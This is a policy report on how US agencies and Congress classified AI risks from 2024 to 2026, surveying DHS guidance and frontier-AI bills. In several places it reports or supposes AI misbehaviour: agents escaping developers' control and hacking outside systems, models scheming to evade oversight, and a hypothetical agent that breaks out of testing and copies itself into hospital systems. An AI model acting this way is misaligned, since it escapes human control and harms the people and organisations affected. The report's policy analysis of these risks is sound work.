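The lead agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline. GAO found DHS partly responsible because it did not ask agencies, in its first template, to give the likelihood or level of risk or to match precautions to risks. In an improved template of August 2024, CISA asked agencies to match precautions to specific uses of AI and to include some quantitative measures, such as percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the new template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

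DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the remaining gaps quickly and expected to finish new guidance by 31 March 2025. The next round of assessments was due in January, so the agencies would have had to write them without that guidance. The requirement for yearly AI assessments ended when the order was rescinded on 20 January. A 2021 statute still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general, and they can choose to include AI.

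The assessments may contain sensitive information, so GAO did not identify which agency or sector had which gaps. The public therefore cannot tell, for example, whether the assessment for electricity was better than the one for water.

### Who should do what: the framework of November 2024

The guidelines were for infrastructure owners and operators, who often buy their AI from other companies. DHS had an advisory committee, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which Executive Order 14110 had told it to set up. The Board saw a need for guidance on what each layer of the AI supply chain should do, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). In November 2024 DHS published a voluntary framework that kept the three categories and divided responsibility for reducing the risks among five groups. The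 law firm Alston & Bird summarizes what it asks of each:

- **Cloud and computing providers** should scan their systems for threats or let customers do so, plan for outages, and give customers a clear way to report suspicious activity.
- **AI developers** should look for dangerous capabilities, test their models under a wide range of conditions, and give infrastructure customers what they need to assess the risks themselves.
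- **Infrastructure owners and operators** should keep people involved in consequential decisions and tell the public how they use AI.
- **Civil society** should help develop standards and educate the public and policymakers.
- **The public sector** should fund responsible AI practices and avoid discriminatory uses of AI.

Only the first three groups are layers of a supply chain. Dividing tasks among them is useful because each task goes to a group that can do it. A rural power company can require a person to approve any shutdown, but it can't study the inner workings of the large model its software depends on. A cloud provider might notice the same attack on several customers when each customer sees only its own part.

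The framework's advice to developers covers more than the three categories suggest. It recommends that they identify capabilities related to "autonomous activity", the physical and life sciences, and cybersecurity, and that they make sure models reflect human values and goals. The second recommendation is close to the concern about misaligned goals that NIST had dropped from its Generative AI Profile four months earlier, but the framework treats it as a task for developers rather than a separate risk category.

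Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told reporters that the framework was practical guidance rather than "a document that advances theories". All 23 members of the Board supported it, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, and Mayorkas expected them to apply it and persuade others to do the same. Enforcement depended mainly on these efforts. If a developer skipped the tests for autonomous activity, a power company could require them in its contract or buy elsewhere, but most utilities are too small to have much influence over a leading AI company.

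### The report on AI and weapons of mass destruction

DHS covered CBRN weapons in a separate report. Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 had directed it to report on which types of AI models might present CBRN risks, how AI could help counter those risks, and what rules the government should consider for training, releasing and using such models.

DHS issued the report on 29 April 2024, the same day as the infrastructure guidelines, and made it public in June. It warned that wide access to advanced AI could create "novel risks to the homeland" by helping malicious people conceive and carry out CBRN attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). It also described AI as an aid to defenders.

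The report treated access to a laboratory as a remaining barrier, as NIST did that July, but it also pointed to a way around it through "cloud labs", companies where customers order experiments over the internet and machines or staff carry them out. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports DHS's concern that someone could use these labs to develop parts of a weapon stealthily. A person with a chatbot's advice and a cloud lab account might need far less laboratory skill than the novices needed in the 2025 virology trial, who had to do the work by hand.

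DHS also considered the danger of AI in combination with limitations in US biological and chemical security regulations, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. Stricter rules on who can order dangerous materials would help even if nobody could make the models safer.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policies, DHS found that developers already ran their own evaluations and red-team tests but that their approaches varied. Two developers could therefore each report that their model had passed after measuring different things. Grace Dille of MeriTalk reports that DHS recommended third-party tests and, for foundation models, reporting of potential hazards after release. The third-party tests would help with consistency, and the reports could catch hazards that the tests had missed. Neither measure appears in the infrastructure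 scheme's three categories, which describe threats to infrastructure rather than the abilities of a model.

How the two documents classify a chemical attack that terrorists plan with AI depends on its target. An attack on a water system falls under both the infrastructure category of attacks using AI and the CBRN report. An attack on a shopping street fits the infrastructure categories much less closely, though it might kill as many people. The CBRN report handles mass-casualty weapons better because it starts from what AI could help someone make.

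### What remained after January 2025

On the day President Trump took office, DHS's acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, according to a January 2025 letter of objection from Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the Board, effective 7 March. It also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given agencies and infrastructure companies a protected setting for discussing threats. The November 2024 framework had depended on the Board's members to promote it, so losing the Board probably hurt the framework more than losing the order did.

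CISA continued to publish guidance on AI. In December 2025 it issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as a dam's gates or a factory's machines. The document lists ten risks of using AI there:

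- manipulation of AI data, models or software
- poor data
- models that become less accurate as conditions change
- decisions that nobody can explain
- false alarms that distract operators
- difficulty complying with regulations
- overreliance on AI
- poor compatibility with older equipment
- added complexity
- unreliable output

The first risk corresponds to attacks targeting AI systems. The other nine mostly belong under design and implementation failures, so CISA in effect split up the 2024 category that was hardest to act on. Operators can take specific action on each of the nine. If staff rely too much on AI, for example, the guidance suggests training them to check its output with other sensors or their own senses. Such training seems to be needed. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes an industry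 coalition's report citing a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

CISA and its partners advised that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They noted that language models are typically used in offices and business systems, while simpler predictive models monitor the machinery. This advice is the closest CISA's guidance comes to OMB's approach, because it depends on what the AI is doing, but it is not binding.

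The document also describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Under "Risk", it lists only replacing equipment too early. Missing a failing generator could cause a blackout, although the company's requirements do include reliable detection of failures. Estimates of each error's likelihood and harm would have made the two easy to compare. A year earlier, GAO had found that the sector assessments lacked such estimates.

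The December 2025 list covers AI that operators install themselves, so it doesn't include attacks using AI. CISA addressed these attacks again in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a bulletin of 1 December 2026 about hacking software in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such software, including at critical infrastructure organizations.

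According to the bulletin, these tools let attackers work faster and reach more organizations, but don't change their tactics or the weaknesses they exploit. This is close to what the lead agencies had predicted in early 2024. CISA's advice is mostly familiar, such as taking equipment off the public internet and installing security updates promptly. A utility can follow it without knowing whether an attack involved AI, so the label "attacks using AI" is of limited help to defenders.

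The three categories seem to have largely dropped out of use, at least under their original names. According to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026), CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, now divides the subject into securing AI models, using AI for cyber defense, and making sure organizations understand the governance and data risks of AI. His list covers CISA's work, so it includes a benefit of AI alongside the risks. It has no clear place for an AI system that fails without an attacker, except perhaps under governance. CISA and the NSA addressed model escapes in voluntary guidance in October 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). That guidance is for frontier model developers, so a power company whose own AI system goes wrong would get more help from the December 2025 document.

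## How the 2024 congressional reports classified AI risks, and the bills that followed

Unlike DHS, which could only advise the companies that run power plants and train AI models, Congress can pass laws that bind them. In 2024, three groups of its members published documents on what such laws should cover.

Three groups in Congress classified AI risks differently in 2024. The Senate's AI working group sorted them by policy area, such as elections or privacy. Four other senators considered only the worst disasters that AI might help cause. A House task force organized its report by industry and issue, from farming to copyright. These documents show where members of Congress placed catastrophic risk before 2026, when AI agents escaped their developers' control and many more lawmakers began writing bills about such risk.

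### The Senate Roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the fall of 2023 the group held nine forums with more than 150 experts. It published its conclusions in May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Roadmap.

The first forum was general. The other eight each had a theme, and the Roadmap took its categories from these themes, with a section of the same title for each. These categories suited the senators' purpose of dividing work among the Senate's committees, but they don't help readers decide which risks are worst.

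In the section "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", the senators discussed how to classify AI without naming any harms. They noted that experts had proposed sorting models by computing power, number of parameters or use. They preferred a system based on what a model can do, updated regularly as research advances. Committees could look for "proxy metrics" to use until tests could measure a capability directly.

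They also asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release. In the meantime, they encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards, which the industry would write itself and nobody would enforce.

The group addressed weapons in other sections. Under innovation, it supported funding to assess CBRN threats that AI makes worse. Under national security, it warned that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons and pointed committees to earlier recommendations on keeping adversaries from building them.

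The national security section also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The senators said that experts don't agree on a definition of AGI or on how to tell when somebody has built it. They asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely it is and how great its risks would be, and then write policy based on that work.

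The Roadmap puts AGI under national security, which makes it partly a question of what rivals are building. The senators asked for long-term monitoring of adversaries' work on AGI, but the Roadmap doesn't discuss the possibility that an American company could lose control of its own system.

The Roadmap's most drastic category is for AI systems that would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify them. It asked committees to work out when a system would meet that description, but did not suggest a test. As an example to follow, it pointed to the Energy Department's treatment of "Restricted Data," which covers information about making nuclear weapons. That information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. If Congress applied the same idea to AI, a company's model might be classified as soon as it was trained.

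### What became of the "doomsday" forum

The senators' eighth forum, held in December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The resulting section of the Roadmap is titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control. The phrase "doomsday scenarios" appears in the Roadmap's introduction, in a list of potential risks that also includes changes to the workforce, but no recommendation uses it.

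The senators dropped both "doomsday" and "alignment" as terms. "Doomsday" was a poor name for a legal category because it describes how bad an outcome is without identifying what would cause it, but "alignment" named a specific technical problem.

*U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, found few calls for explicit guardrails in the Roadmap. The Roadmap's most concrete number is a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defense. IBM's chief executive praised the Roadmap, but *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) described most reactions as negative.

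### Four senators and four extreme risks

A month before the Roadmap came out, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican), Jack Reed (Democrat), Jerry Moran (Republican) and Angus King (independent) sent the working group their own framework. The framework covered only AI-enabled biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators left bias, disinformation and job losses to other legislation.

A model would have come under their framework if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110, and if it met one of two further conditions. Either it was a broadly capable general-purpose model, or its developer intended it for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The government would then have stepped in at three points:

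1. Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were and report large purchases.
2. Developers would notify a federal body before training such a model, protect it from theft and build in safeguards against the four risks.
3. Developers would need a license before release. A model with low risk could go out with open weights, while one with higher risk might be limited to vetted customers.

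The senators offered several choices for the federal body, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

A license would have depended only on safeguards against the four risks, so an official could not have withheld one over a chatbot's political opinions. That limit made licensing easier to defend, but it also left out loss of control. An agent that broke into other companies' computers could have fallen under the cyber risk, but hiding its aims from its developer would not, by itself, have fallen under any of the four.

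In December 2024 the four senators, with Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned much of this into a bill to create a safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

### The House task force

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu led the House task force, which had 24 members, half from each party. Its December 2024 report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Some chapters cover an industry, such as agriculture, health care or financial services. Others cover an issue, such as privacy, civil rights, energy use or whether federal law should override state law.

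This arrangement follows from the task force's principles, which were to ask first whether AI had created a new problem or only changed an old one, to rely on the agencies that already oversee each industry, and to legislate step by step. A bank regulator, for instance, would handle AI in lending because it already understands lending.

The House AI task force's report has no chapter on catastrophic risk or loss of control. The task force considered CBRN weapons in its discussion of open-weight models, where it found limited evidence for restricting such models and recommended continued monitoring, much as NTIA had in July 2024. The lack of a chapter on loss of control follows from the report's sector-based approach, since no industry regulator is responsible for that risk.

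| | Senate Roadmap | Four senators' framework | House task force report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Sorted by | Policy area | Type of disaster | Industry and issue |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Under innovation funding and national security | Three of the four risks | Under open models |
| Loss of control | Not named; AGI is under national security | Not named | No chapter |
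| Jobs | A section on the workforce | Left out | A chapter on education and the workforce |
| Main remedy | Committees write laws; companies test | Licenses for the largest models | Existing regulators act, step by step |

Obernolte and Lieu have since moved toward legislation on catastrophic risk. Obernolte introduced a bill in 2026 that would let the government halt a dangerous model, and Lieu plans to push one requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. Neither idea was prominent in the report they led.

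### The Hawley-Blumenthal list of "adverse AI incidents"

In September 2025 Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would require the Energy Department to start a testing program within 90 days. Developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to take part before deployment or face steep daily fines. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

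The program would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines as covering loss of control, "scheming behavior", weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties or competition. In AI research, a model schemes when it hides its real aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. The senators thus put deception back in a federal list 14 months after NIST dropped it from the Generative AI Profile.

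This is the only federal list of its length that covers misuse, misalignment and structural risk, but its items require different kinds of tests. Testers can check whether a model lies by setting up a situation in which it would gain from lying. Damage to competition can't be tested this way because it depends on a company's prices, contracts and rivals. The Energy Department runs nuclear weapons laboratories and has little experience of markets.

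The list is broad, but the rule for who must take part is narrow and hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The Senate working group had wanted a system that allowed regular updates. Under this bill, Congress would have to vote each time more efficient training methods made the threshold obsolete.

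### The drafts and frameworks of 2026

Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, places the draft in the same week of June as President Trump's order on covered frontier models. The draft would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier models, and it uses the 10^26 threshold again. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that a developer could structure its training to stay below such a threshold. Like Heim and Koessler, she would use a threshold only to pick out models for scrutiny. She would also add tests for dangerous capabilities, a check for large changes after training, and an analysis of how the developer releases the model.

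The same two members took a different approach to danger in the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending proposals, explains that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order if a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could restrict development and internal use as well as release, so it could cover an agent that escapes during testing.

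The White House published its own recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for AI, in March 2026. Most concern matters such as child safety, creators' rights, free speech and overriding state AI laws, and the framework has no category for dangerous models. On frontier AI, the administration wanted national security agencies to understand what the models can do and, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. Agencies would therefore study catastrophic risk, but developers would have no new duty to prevent it.

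*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal circulated in November, copies the most from older safety systems. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants, but would review only national security matters. Defense contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

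The proposal names no author or sponsor, so it's hard to tell how many votes in Congress it could count on.

The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety level 1 covers work with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola. A scale like this would rank risks by severity, unlike NIST's list of twelve risks and DHS's three categories.

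However, a laboratory usually knows which viruses it stores, and an inspector can measure how much radioactive material a facility holds. Nobody knows all of a new model's abilities when training ends, and fine-tuning can add more. Testing the levels against real incidents, as the proposal requires, would help with hazards that have already caused harm, but less with weapons of mass destruction, where there may be no incidents to learn from. Six months seems very short for this work.

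### Other lists in circulation

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release and before deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could go ahead. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it could also allow the release of a model that was too hard to assess in time.

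Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for governing frontier AI on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the framework would have NIST write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure testing environments. It also proposes human oversight when AI affects decisions about employment, health care or credit, and a way for people to challenge those decisions.

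Anthropic, which would be subject to any of these laws, has given lawmakers a draft bill too. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

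Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new agency. Crowell & Moring reports that their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. This meaning is much narrower than the one in the presidential order that made "super intelligence" the official name for all AI. But if any one criterion were enough, some current models would probably qualify, since they already write code for AI companies and have hacked into outside systems.

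| Proposal | What defines the category | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 training operations; a list of adverse incidents to test for | Energy Department testing before deployment |
| White House framework | No category of dangerous model | National security agencies study frontier models |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 training operations | Transparency, audits and security testing |
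| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk", as the Commerce Secretary finds it | An order to suspend or restrict the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Three named risks, above $1 billion or 50 people | A judge can suspend the model |
| American AI Security Act | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | NSA review before release |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | Safeguards for each level; examiners inside companies |

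### One escape under several proposals

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased agent that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The agent breaks out of its test environment, gets into the billing systems of two hospitals and copies itself there. Engineers stop it after two days, by which time it has cost the hospitals $40 million but hurt nobody.

- Under the four senators' framework of 2024, the developer should already have notified the government and built in safeguards against cyber risk. The break-in might show that those safeguards were inadequate, but the license would come up only at release.
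- Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this looks like a loss-of-control incident of the kind that the Energy Department would test for. The main penalty applies to deploying a model without taking part in the program, and the company hasn't deployed it.
- Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would not normally have seen the agent yet.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the incident. The Commerce Secretary could then stop further testing, but would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. An event that cost $40 million is weak evidence of that unless the next escape could be far worse.
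- Under Anthropic's draft, the agent has evaded its developer's controls, so the type of risk qualifies. The government would still have to convince a judge that a future escape could plausibly pass $1 billion or 50 casualties.
- Under the November proposal, federal examiners would already be at the company and could have checked the test environment before the agent ran.

Half of these proposals would give the government little power to act until the company wanted to release the agent, but the harm happened during testing. Applying the rules earlier would probably help more in this case than adding another hazard to the list.

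### Extreme-risk lists or sector-by-sector law?

Supporters of sector-specific law can point out that the agencies and penalties already exist. If a hospital's software gives patients the wrong dose, health regulators know what a safe dose is and how hospitals work. A list of extreme risks does not protect those patients, or someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased model. Such harms are happening now, and nobody has yet used AI to cause a mass-casualty attack.

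Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related argument, that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. "P(doom)" is a person's guess at the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The two writers, who have long criticized apocalyptic claims about the environment, expect the useful measures to be more readily available and less sweeping than either side supposes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, some critics blamed poor programming and ordinary security failures. If they were right, computer security laws could address much of the problem without a new category for catastrophic AI.

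But a sector regulator usually has power over a product only once someone in its sector uses it. No health or banking agency can inspect an agent that is still in a developer's test environment, even though the agent could affect hospitals and banks if it escaped. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent examination of advanced models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Learning from mistakes or relying on lawsuits would also work badly for a biological attack, since the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

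Extreme-risk laws also apply to few companies. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations imposes no costs on a small business that doesn't train such a model. This may be why the approach has attracted members of both parties who disagree about discrimination or privacy rules.

A fixed list of hazards dates quickly. The four senators left out loss of control in 2024, but by late 2026 it was in Cantwell's framework, Anthropic's draft and the November proposal. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill still doesn't appear to include it. Congress could let an agency add hazards, or use a general phrase such as "catastrophic risk", but companies would then find it harder to predict when the government might stop them. Given how uncertain the hazards are, some discretion seems worth the reduced predictability, provided a company can challenge an order quickly in court.

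The two approaches mostly deal with different harms, and Cantwell's framework includes both. They conflict mainly over state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws, and CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would override some of them. If Congress passed a law covering only a short list of catastrophes and also overrode state rules on other harms, people could have less protection in hiring or health care than before. That is a good reason to limit any federal override to the risks the federal law covers.

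### After the November elections

The Senate came close to a bipartisan bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. On the same day, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

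Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act would have to reintroduce them. The Great American AI Act is only a draft, and the White House and November frameworks are not bills.

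Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She would need other Republicans instead. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, gives the numbers in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so on the figures above, Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. AP reported on 4 December 2026, in *Beyond Nvidia,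 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

Some Republicans are interested, including Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce Committee chairman, who told reporters that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures might win veto-proof majorities, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and kill switches. Congress could protect whistleblowers without agreeing on which models are dangerous, but incident reports would require it to define an incident.

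## The change from safety to security in federal documents from 2025

While members of Congress drafted lists of catastrophic risks, the executive branch changed the words it uses for AI risk. Between January 2025 and September 2026, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the names of the federal testing center and its consortium and told NIST to delete several subjects from its Framework. It also made ideological bias a reason to reject a product, and finally replaced the term "artificial intelligence."

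The change from "safety" to "security" could be in name only, with the same people doing the same work. It could also mean that the government now cares mainly about adversaries who misuse AI, or that the documents no longer cover some subjects at all. Each reading fits some of the documents.

### The rescission and Executive Order 14179

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. That order revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and contained no separate reason for revoking the one on AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, on the grounds that the AI order held back innovation and pushed "radical left-wing ideas" into AI development. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the platform.

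Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its policy, in the text that CustomsMobile reprints, is to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. President Biden's first principle had been that AI must be safe and secure. Of Trump's three aims, only national security gives agencies an obvious reason to study dangerous models, and most federal work on them has since been treated as a national security matter.

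Executive Order 14179 did not create any risk categories. In it, President Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under President Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. OMB therefore replaced its memorandum on agencies' own uses of AI. NIST left the Generative AI Profile unchanged. The definition of AI also stayed the same, since both presidents took it from the 2020 statute.

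Trump's later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called the Biden order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description does not fit the Biden order's reporting duty for powerful models well, because the Commerce Department expected the duty to affect at most 15 companies. The criticism makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, because Biden had asked agencies for guidance and possible rules on subjects ranging from housing to patents. Vice President Vance gave a broader reason in Paris in February 2025, when he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

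### From safety institute to standards center

NIST's testing center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its stated goal was to advance the science of AI safety. NIST also ran a consortium of outside organizations, which had about 200 members when it launched in 2024. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST, and NIST changed its terms in March 2025.

Wired compared the two versions and reported that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The old agreement encouraged members to find and fix models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. The new one left that out, along with work on labeling synthetic content and tracking where content came from.

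On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center would still evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

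Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but the word must include dangerous abilities that testers can show in a laboratory, because biosecurity is one of his examples and nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Deception by AI models can also be shown this way. In December 2024 the research group Apollo Research reported that several leading models had tried to get around oversight in experiments when their assigned goal conflicted with what their developers wanted. Lutnick's examples do not include deception, but the words "such as" allow for it.

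The range of risks covered in federal documents had already begun to narrow under President Biden. In July 2024, NIST limited its Generative AI Profile to risks with an existing evidence base and cut misaligned goals from the text.

The center's job also includes checking adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior". This allows testers to look for a model that hides what it is doing if a foreign adversary may have planted the behavior. Lutnick's statement does not clearly cover the same behavior when it arises by accident in an American company's model.

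In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping the word "safety". The National reports that NIST wanted the name to reflect new goals, including AI innovation and adoption, and that the consortium would "continue some of its previous work". It was to have six task groups on measurement and evaluation, but by October it had a Task Group 8 on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of that group commented on the federal guidance about AI agents that break through their operators' limits.

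| What changed | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the main presidential order | "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2023) | "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (January 2025) |
| Consortium members' agreement | "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" | "reducing ideological bias" (March 2025) |
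| Name of the testing center | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| The center's focus | The science of AI safety | "demonstrable risks" to national security (June 2025) |
| The consortium's purpose | "safe and trustworthy AI" | "AI innovation and adoption" (May 2026) |

### What the AI Action Plan removed and added

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The Plan's recommended actions have no legal force of their own, but most have a lead agency, and agencies have treated them as assignments. One is for NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The Framework's online edition now carries a notice of this instruction. The White House presented the change as protecting free speech.

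The Framework contains less on these subjects than the instruction implies. One item under Govern recommends that organizations prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk. Another, under Measure, recommends that they assess the environmental impact of training models, and NIST would have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change.

NIST covers misinformation mainly in its Generative AI Profile, which the instruction doesn't mention. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile too, it might remove the information integrity category, though it could keep the category's many actions on provenance under another heading, such as fraud.

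The White House's AI Action Plan also warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers. The hazards are much the same as in Executive Order 14110, but companies take part in the evaluations voluntarily.

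The Plan's biosecurity measures focus on the supply of DNA, which companies make to order and which anyone building a virus from its genetic code needs. The Plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. It also recommends that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone rejected by one company can't simply order from another. President Biden's order had also tied federal research money to screening. The Plan adds enforcement, and its measures would apply whether or not a chatbot had helped the buyer.

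The Plan comes closest to addressing misalignment in its section on interpretability and control. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In AI safety, control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommended a research program in both fields. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

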